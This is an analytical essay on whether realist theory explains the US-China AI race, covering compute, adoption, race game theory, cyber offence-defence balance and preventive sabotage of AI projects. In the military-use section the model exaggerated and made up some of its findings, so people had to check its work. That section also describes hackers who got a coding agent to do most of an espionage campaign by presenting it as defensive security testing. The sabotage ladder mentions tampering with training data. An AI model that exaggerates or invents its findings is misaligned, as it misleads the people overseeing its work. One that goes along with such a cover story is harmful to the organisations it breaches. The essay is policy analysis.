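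The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies will exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share coming from debt. China relies on state banks and debt instead of capital markets, which makes its spending harder to compare.

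Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that the leader is in danger because a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, commitments around the world, and generous welfare at home. Their main example is Britain. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

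Watt rejects the financial part of this argument. He argues that a state that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts in that currency, so the interest bill is not a crushing burden, but the state can run out of real resources, such as workers, machines and electricity. Real resources seem to be the better test of whether a country can sustain the race, and they also fit how realists measure power. The United States shows some signs of strain by this standard. Furman found that American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that spending on building factories fell 22% in a year. AI is not necessarily the cause, but the boom does push up interest rates, which makes other investment more expensive.

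### Who uses the models

If Ding is right that power comes from spreading a technology widely, adoption matters more than having the best model. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that American firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most used it lightly or not at all.

Comparable figures for Chinese firms are harder to find, but China now installs more industrial robots than the United States, according to BestHub. This is some evidence that its factories adopt automation readily. China also leads in research papers, citations and total patents, though the United States has more high-impact patents. Papers and patents are weak evidence of power, because a country can produce many of both without using the ideas.

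Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are competing in other ways besides the race to the frontier, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Beijing was already interested in wide use of AI in 2017. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt note that a State Council plan from that year called for world-leading Chinese AI companies and for AI to spread through the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. On this view, a Chinese model that is somewhat worse than the American ones can still succeed if it is cheap and used around the world.

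American infrastructure helps Chinese AI models reach customers abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) points out that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. But anyone can run an open-weight model on American chips, and at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese developers can earn money from this too. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it once their annual sales pass $20 million.

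This makes the compute figures less decisive than they look. If an American-owned data centre in Brazil serves a Chinese model to a Brazilian bank, the chips count towards the American share of compute, but the Chinese company gains the user. The data centre's owner still earns the rent and could in principle refuse to host the model. How much influence China gains from such users is uncertain, because customers can keep running an open-weight model without its developer.

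Chinese models have made less progress in the United States. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of Americans who used AI used open models, many of which are Chinese. In one set of payment data, the share among businesses was also below 6%. Open models have made much more progress on services that let heavy users switch easily between models, which may be an early sign of wider use.

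### Growth and productivity

Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to Barack Obama, has produced the clearest estimate of AI's effect on the American economy. In November 2026 he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to calculate how the economy would differ without the data centre boom. He found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he included the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, the estimated effect on GDP rose to about 0.6%, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

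The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1% of GDP went on imports, which add to other countries' output. Even if the spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP every year, the boom alone would raise GDP by only about 0.7% by the end of 2028. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

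These figures also measure at most part of what matters to a realist. Building a data centre raises GDP during construction, as building a stadium would. Latent power depends on how much the economy can produce afterwards, and AI would raise that mainly through productivity. Furman left productivity out of the calculation. He thought he saw signs of a gain, but called them "debatable and not large".

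Some economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American firms had reached the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, a new technology first holds productivity down because firms spend time and money reorganising around it, then pays off later. Productivity growth did rise in 2025, but Carollo and colleagues found that the rise mostly started before generative AI had spread, so AI probably doesn't explain most of it. They still think large and lasting gains are likely eventually.

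### Military use

Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with AI software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and Israel used AI to help select targets in Gaza. These cases show that AI is useful in combat, but they reveal little about the balance between the United States and China, whose forces have not fought each other with AI and could both adopt the same techniques.

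The best-documented case involving both countries is an espionage campaign. In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the hackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the task as defensive security testing. The hackers then left it to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work: finding flaws, stealing passwords, moving through networks and sorting the stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and made some up, so people had to check its work.

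The Chinese group in this case got its capability from an American company. An American lead in models does not automatically give the United States an advantage in using them, as long as a rival's agents can sign up as customers. Anthropic could see what the group was doing, but it would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. This is one reason the progress of Kimi K3 matters, even though it trails the best American models.

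### By the realist measure

Structural realists would look at wealth, population and military force. AI's effect on wealth has been tiny so far. The earlier example used two economies of 100 and 60, which is not far from the real ratio. If AI raised the larger one by 0.6% and did nothing for the smaller one, the larger economy's share of their combined output would rise from 62.5% to about 62.6%. Ordinary differences in growth between the two countries could easily outweigh that within a year.

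AI does not yet replace enough workers to make population much less important to national power. Its effect on military force is harder to judge because governments keep much of the evidence secret. Public evidence shows better tools for hacking and some battlefield tasks, but nothing that would let either country defeat the other more easily than in 2022.

So far, mostly the inputs to power have changed. The United States has gained a larger share of the world's AI compute, at great expense, and both countries have much better models than they had a year ago. Mearsheimer's measures of industrial strength would hardly change as a result, though that may be a fault in the measures. Steel output was a good guide to power when armies needed steel, and compute might become a similar guide if AI comes to do much of a country's research and production. But that is still a forecast, whereas the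 connection between steel and armies was well established by the time Mearsheimer wrote.

The larger changes people expect depend heavily on how AI develops. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of AI companies expect AI that surpasses humans in every field within three to five years, which would transform international politics, while other researchers are sceptical. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what makes a country militarily powerful. He thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries. If he is right, China's factories could matter as much as America's chips, because an army that wants a million cheap drones needs the industrial capacity to build them.

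## What do offensive and defensive realism predict about AI, and which fits the record?

Governments respond to the power they expect a technology to bring, often long before it makes anyone richer or better armed. Offensive and defensive realism therefore both make predictions about AI, even though it has barely changed the balance of power yet. American policy up to late 2026 mostly fits what offensive realism predicts. Chinese policy is harder to classify, and both countries have done things that neither theory explains well.

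### The predictions

Offensive realism starts from the possibility that AI will one day give some state a decisive advantage. No state can be sure how a rival would use that advantage, so the safest course is to get it first and stay ahead. The theory therefore predicts that the leading state will keep trying to widen even a comfortable lead, and will deny its rival whatever it needs to catch up. A state that is behind will copy, steal and build its own supplies, and neither side will rely much on the other's promises. These predictions apply whichever party or ideology is in power. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a leading state that could easily hold its rival back but chose not to.

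In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an interview for the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked Mearsheimer whether AI could end the tragedy he describes. He thought not, because states would still have no higher authority above them. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which changed how states compete but did not stop them from competing. In his view, the United States and China compete today much as the United States and Japan did in the 1930s.

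Defensive realists also expect competition, but of varying intensity. If defending against AI is easy, or if states can see that a rival's systems are defensive, the leading state gains little by pressing its advantage and may provoke its rival. They therefore expect the fiercest competition over the kinds of AI that favour attack. Offensive realists give little weight to a rival's choice of defensive systems, because an aggressor has good reason to look peaceful, as Blagden notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021).

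Both theories predict rivalry over AI, so the existence of rivalry doesn't show which is right. The useful evidence is how the leading state behaves when it is well ahead, and whether governments treat AI that favours attack differently from other AI.

### Mearsheimer's forecast for 2076

Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (*International Security*, summer 2026) traces great-power competition from 1800 and looks fifty years ahead. He counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, when the system was multipolar, whereas the two Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly. He dates the return of multipolarity to about 2017, by which time China had turned its new wealth into military strength. He ranks the United States first today, China a close second and Russia third.

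Mearsheimer expects the same three great powers in 2076, with India as the only possible addition, and he does not expect China to have overtaken the United States. He thinks at least one major crisis between the two is "likely, maybe even highly likely" by then. He expects it would most likely occur over Taiwan or in the South or East China Sea, with some risk that it turns nuclear. Russia and the United States have strong reasons to balance together against China, but Russia has sided with China, which he admits is an anomaly.

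In *International Security @ 50*, Mearsheimer lists the questions he asked about the future: which countries will be great powers, how power will be distributed among them, and how likely they are to fight. Neither the list nor the article's abstract mentions AI.

Mearsheimer's theory gives AI only an indirect role, through its effect on wealth and population. Mearsheimer (2026) argued in *John Mearsheimer on Power Politics and the Iran War* that the war with Iran would have almost no effect on America's place in the balance of power, because a country's military power is "largely a function of its wealth and population size". The United States lost in Vietnam, for example, but won the Cold War 14 years later.

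One of Mearsheimer's main reasons for expecting China to stay behind the United States is that China's population is shrinking and ageing, while the United States can add people through immigration. If AI replaced workers, China's demographic decline would hurt it less. But AI needs compute, and the United States has far more of it, so China could still stay behind, for a different reason than the one Mearsheimer gives.

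The distribution of AI compute also fits poorly with a world of three great powers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the compute that companies use to develop and run frontier systems, leaving about 10% for Russia and everyone else. If compute came to matter as much as steel once did, the world would look more bipolar than Mearsheimer expects. Both he and Waltz hold that this should make great-power war less likely.

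### The race as a game

Much of the disagreement between the two schools is about which game the United States and China are playing. Suppose each must either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back and develop it more carefully, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
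| Race | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4 and holding back is worth 3, and if the rival races, racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 1. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking them.

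Now suppose racing makes AI less safe, so a state that races alone may win with a system it can't control, and such a win is worth only 2.5. A state now does best to hold back if its rival does, though racing is still its best reply if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

What a state should do in a stag hunt depends on how far it trusts its rival. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, then:

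- holding back is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* on average;
- racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q* on average.

These are equal when *q* is two-thirds, so restraint makes sense only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint too. The threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 1, a state needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back, and if it is worth 1.5, 50% is enough. Jervis's argument about the hydrogen bomb works the same way.

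Offensive realists in effect assume the prisoner's dilemma, because they think superiority is the best guarantee of survival and therefore worth more than mutual restraint. They would expect states to race even in many stag hunts, because *q* is a guess about intentions and they doubt any state can make that guess with enough confidence. Defensive realists think many rivalries are stag hunts, and that a state can raise its rival's confidence by doing things an aggressor would be reluctant to do.

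Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each game applies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country rushes, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. If only one rushes, the careful country finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than half.

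Ignoring the shared danger, a country that rushes against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and mutual restraint is stable if it is less. Suppose coming first is worth 10 (*A*), coming second is worth 2 (*B*), and the careful country wins a quarter of the time (*x*). The gain from rushing is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so restraint can last only if the harm to each country from the shared danger (*c*) is more than 2. If coming second were worth 6, the gain would fall to 1.

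In this model, the difference between coming first and coming second drives the race, whatever the size of the prize. Restraint is easier if followers can catch up within months and harder if the winner can lock in its lead. The model also explains why one side's restraint achieves so little. Both countries are in danger as soon as either rushes, so a country that expects its rival to rush gains no safety by being careful. That assumption is probably too bleak, because two careless projects are presumably more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

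In a version of the model where the race runs over many rounds, the money that countries earn along the way also matters. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development earns more in the meantime. But careful development may well earn less for companies that make their money by selling the best model.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for how dangerous AI would have to be to turn the race into a stag hunt. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that restraint can last once the two sides trust each other. How much trust they need depends on how bad losing would be, which the rule leaves out. Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently.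 One reader objected that powerful AI might save an ageing leader from dying of old age, which would make winning look much better.

Some people treat the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a large lead could use some of it to work on safety, whereas a country in a close race could not. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that this assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead, and that Washington would then choose to use its lead for safety. The second assumption seems especially weak to an offensive realist, who would expect the leader to keep trying to extend its lead.

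### Jervis's four combinations

The payoffs in these games depend partly on the technology. Jervis combined the two conditions described earlier to get four possible worlds, and AI does not fit entirely into any one of them.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell offensive systems from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to arm like aggressors. *Example: a model that finds software flaws, when owners are slow to fix them.* | States still alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe without threatening the rest. *Example: the same model, when owners fix flaws quickly.* |
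| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can identify themselves and get some warning of aggression, but aggression may pay. *Example: a system that only plans strikes on missile silos.* | Doubly stable: peaceful states can be safe and be seen to be peaceful. *Example: software that only installs repairs.* |

The most capable AI systems belong in the top row. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this in a chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear programmes need specialised facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often do the same thing. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies make military AI recognisable,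 for example by running it on distinct hardware. If that worked, it would move AI from the top row to the bottom.

Rivals also find it hard to judge how strong each other's AI is. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can disagree in good faith about which is ahead. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, thinks a long period of such ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps is right that ambiguity worsens the security dilemma, but a race gives governments and companies strong reasons for secrecy, so racing seems unlikely to produce the openness she wants.

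Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the field. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that the war in Ukraine arguably favours the defence, because cheap drones and sensors have made massed attacks with armoured vehicles extremely expensive. In biology, by contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

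James Fearon argues in the same collection as Kreps that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect missile defence. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the actual attack. If he is right, the defender's advantage is most secure where the stakes are highest, though leaders may still fear that it isn't.

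A technology that took away a little of attackers' advantage could leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that both fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage. They then have to arm heavily to deter each other, and any war between them is large. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage.

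### Does AI favour the attacker in cyberspace?

Cyber operations are the best place to test the offence–defence balance, because AI has already changed them. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance depends on the two organisations involved, especially on how well each manages complicated technology. She rejected the common view that attackers have a built-in advantage because they need to find only one gap while defenders have to close them all. Attackers often succeed because defenders run their systems badly, but causing precise physical damage is expensive. She estimated that Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

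Slayton's point is about who is fighting, but AI also changes how much searching each side can do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the balance changes when both sides invest more. They compare investing in defense to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, as the German army went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the spending to finish the wall therefore much more than doubles the protection.

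A simple example shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search independently and find the same proportion. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

| Proportion of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, more searching for gaps in a defense helps the attacker at first, because it turns up gaps that the defender has not yet closed. Later it helps the defender, because few gaps remain. If AI makes searching much easier for everyone, attackers could have an advantage for some years and then lose it.

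That hopeful outcome depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If the defender in the example finds 90% of the flaws but repairs only half of those in time, the attacker has about 50 to use instead of 9. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. AI most obviously speeds up finding flaws, while repairs are still constrained by people, budgets and old equipment.

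Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers are still gaining. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested the best public models on a simulated attack on a company. In eighteen months, the models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65. None of those models finished the attack, though by July the strongest American models could often complete the separate 32-step test described earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. That would put many organisations near the middle of the table or in the worse position of the slow repairer.

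Well-defended systems are faring better. The centre found that AI attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and the real campaigns analysts have studied relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. AI has not yet got attackers into systems whose owners take basic precautions. This supports Slayton's view that there is no single balance between offence and defence in cyberspace. A defensive realist should still expect hard competition over cyber AI, because attacking weak targets takes few resources and a rival can't tell whether a state is looking for flaws to fix them or to use them.

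### The American and Chinese record

American strategy looks much like what offensive realism predicts. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Administrations of both parties have restricted China's access to advanced chips. Structural realists expect this continuity. Defensive realists have a harder time explaining why a country already well ahead in compute pursued these policies.

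American conduct has been less consistent. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. The loosening is also close to the strongest evidence there could be against offensive realism, since the leader had an easy way to hold its rival back and partly gave it up. An offensive realist could answer that sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. But if the theory can justify both selling the chips and refusing to sell them, it predicts little about chip policy.

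Other decisions look like mistakes under either theory. Rendall and colleagues report that the government lost most of the federal employees who worked on AI when it set out to dismiss recent hires in early 2025, whereas a state that thought its survival might depend on AI would have kept them.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order followed concern about how well such models can attack computer systems; a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

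Offensive realism explains the wish to keep such a tool from China. Defensive realism better explains why the government restricted only models with an unusual capacity for attack. But the order also took those models away from allies and American businesses, which no theory of relative power would justify.

China's official strategy is ambitious too. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put more weight on using AI and set targets for spreading it through most of the economy by the end of the decade. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the idea that China is in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

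If that is right, it favours defensive realism, because a great power is declining to compete for what might be the largest military advantage in history. An offensive realist could reply that China may be holding back only because it lacks the chips, that it may think, as Ding does, that wide use of AI is the surer route to power, or that it may be racing in secret. The chip shortage is the most convincing explanation, since it is clear in the compute figures. Secrecy is the least useful, because it would make the theory compatible with any evidence.

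Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to join in. This is the spiral Jervis described, but so far the two countries' behaviour does not clearly fit it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition because military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending did in real arms races. He thinks the rivalry looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. The two armed forces may even be modernising in parallel, each doing much of what it would have done anyway.

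Companies complicate the test further, because some of the conduct a realist would want to explain is theirs and not a government's. Segal points out that the ability to build new models, and much of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, lies mainly with the leading laboratories. An offensive realist would expect China to guard its best models, for example, but Chinese developers publish some of them because they are also businesses looking for customers.

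China's intentions would be easier to judge if it had more chips. If its developers had enough compute to compete at the frontier and Beijing still put most of it into ordinary commercial use, a chip shortage could no longer explain China's restraint. If Beijing instead directed the new chips into a national effort to build superintelligence first, offensive realists would have been right to discount the earlier restraint.

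## Could fear of a rival's AI lead cause a preventive attack?

A state that expects to lose the race for AI can also attack its rival now to keep it from becoming stronger later, which strategists call a preventive attack. This would make sense only to leaders who believed that the rival's lead was about to become decisive, that an attack would stop it, and that their country could bear the response. Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China very hard to justify on these grounds. Secret sabotage is more likely, because a government may think nobody will trace it.

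### The commitment problem

War is puzzling if governments are rational, as Mearsheimer assumes great powers are. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons they might still fail to reach one.

Private information is one obstacle to a peaceful settlement. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia was confident of winning and made no real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much better than Russia how good the Japanese army had become. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A government with a secret AI capability would face much the same problem.

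The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. It may sincerely promise to be generous later, but under anarchy no court can enforce the promise. A declining state that expects worse terms every year may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when a declining state would attack a rising rival. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for five years. If they fight, each loses 10, and the winner gets the full 100 every year from then on. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth half of 500, minus 10, or 240.

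Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 20% next year. To keep the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the rising state will be strong enough to dictate terms, so the declining state will get only what a war would then be worth to it, which is 20% of the remaining 400, minus 10, or 70. Peace is worth at most 170 in total, so the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 40%, a war next year would be worth 150 and peace could be worth up to 250, so it does not attack.

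The rising state might choose to offer better terms than this, but it can credibly promise only so much. In the first case, it could get 310 by fighting next year (80% of 400, minus 10), so nobody would believe a promise to accept less. That leaves at most 90 for the declining state, and even the most generous credible peace is worth 190 to it.

| Declining state's chance next year | Cost of war to each side | War now | Peace if the rising state dictates later terms | Most generous believable peace | Does attacking pay? |
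|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 240 | 170 | 190 | Yes |
| 40% | 10 | 240 | 250 | 270 | No |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 100 | 380 | No |

In the last row, the cost of war rises to 200, as it might with nuclear retaliation. An immediate war is then worth only 50 to the declining state. It would get more than that from the first year of peace alone, so it does better not to attack.

Under Powell's general condition, no believable promise can prevent the attack if the shift in power is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting. The shift is measured by how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next. In the first row, those prospects improve from 240 to 310, a shift of 70, while peace saves only 20. In the last row, the shift is still 70, but peace saves 400.

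The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Whether it is depends on how AI changes the balance of power. If the advantage comes through ordinary economic growth, the yearly shift will be small and a declining state risks little by waiting, but if AI starts to speed up AI research, the shift could be large and sudden.

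The example also overstates what an attacker would gain, because in it a single war settles the outcome for all five years. Bombing a data centre would only delay the rival until it built another one, which is worth much less.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account of how states might act on these fears is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive whose Foreign Affairs essay was mentioned earlier, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation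 of sabotage should discourage states from starting.

They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Their ladder of possible attacks runs from spying to open conflict:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil it, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints.
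3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because AI projects are so hard to protect from such attacks. Building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding about data centres instead of trying to shield them. They would also put the largest data centres far from cities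 and have governments spell out which projects would provoke an attack.

The argument rests on realist premises. MAIM is in effect a form of balancing, in which states hold the leader back instead of arming against it. Preventive attacks have been proposed before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The US government did not go through with the idea.

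Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified a weak point in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give in. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth nothing, and an attempt that ends in sabotage loses 5. The state should try if it has even a 5% chance of avoiding sabotage. If failure instead brought nuclear retaliation and a loss of 10,000, the state would need about a 99% chance of success.

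Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would steer the rival towards safer ones, and protecting itself would use up money it could have spent on research. If the rival pressed on, its intentions would be clear. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not reassuring, because Iran went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet attack, and the sabotage eventually gave way to air strikes. That history looks more like a long campaign of attacks than like a threat that nobody has to carry out.

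### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney checked MAIM against the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable and found most of those conditions missing or doubtful.

The first problem is seeing what a rival is doing. Satellites can find large data centres, and analysts can estimate how many chips they contain, but not what the chips are for. The same site might serve ordinary customers one month and train a dangerous model the next. This is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. AI systems might even do the inspecting and report only whether a site was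 building a forbidden kind of model. That could work, but if MAIM depends on inspections, it can't already be the default that Hendrycks and colleagues say it is.

Both sides are partly right about how vulnerable AI programmes are. Spying on AI companies is fairly easy for a capable state. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. Stopping a whole national programme is much harder, because a country can rebuild a data centre or spread its training runs over several sites. To hit the largest AI data centres, the United States would have to strike only a handful of sites in China, while China would have to strike dozens in the United States. But China is behind, so it has more reason to consider an attack.

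Better security for AI projects would not necessarily make things safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage impractical. If projects could also resist cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and a stand-off that depended on them would be dangerously unstable.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance, not by punishing anyone afterwards. They are right about the saboteur, but the victim still has to decide how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. A company could also make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary bug for a Chinese or American attack. And a rival that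 doesn't notice the sabotage won't learn from it that it has gone too far.

Another difficulty is deciding on the red lines, the actions that would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should treat as crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that a somewhat vague line can still deter, since the United States has threatened to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without ever specifying how devastating it would have to be.

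Even this line would be hard to apply. By OpenAI's own figures, the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help has been rising, and no point on that scale marks when a rival should attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, raised the opposite worry, that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. If those projections are wrong, a state that waited for proof would act too late, and one that knew this would be tempted to act on suspicion.

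A state that could find and reach its target, and knew when to strike, might still be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American domination. Most governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once officials understand the stakes, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did.

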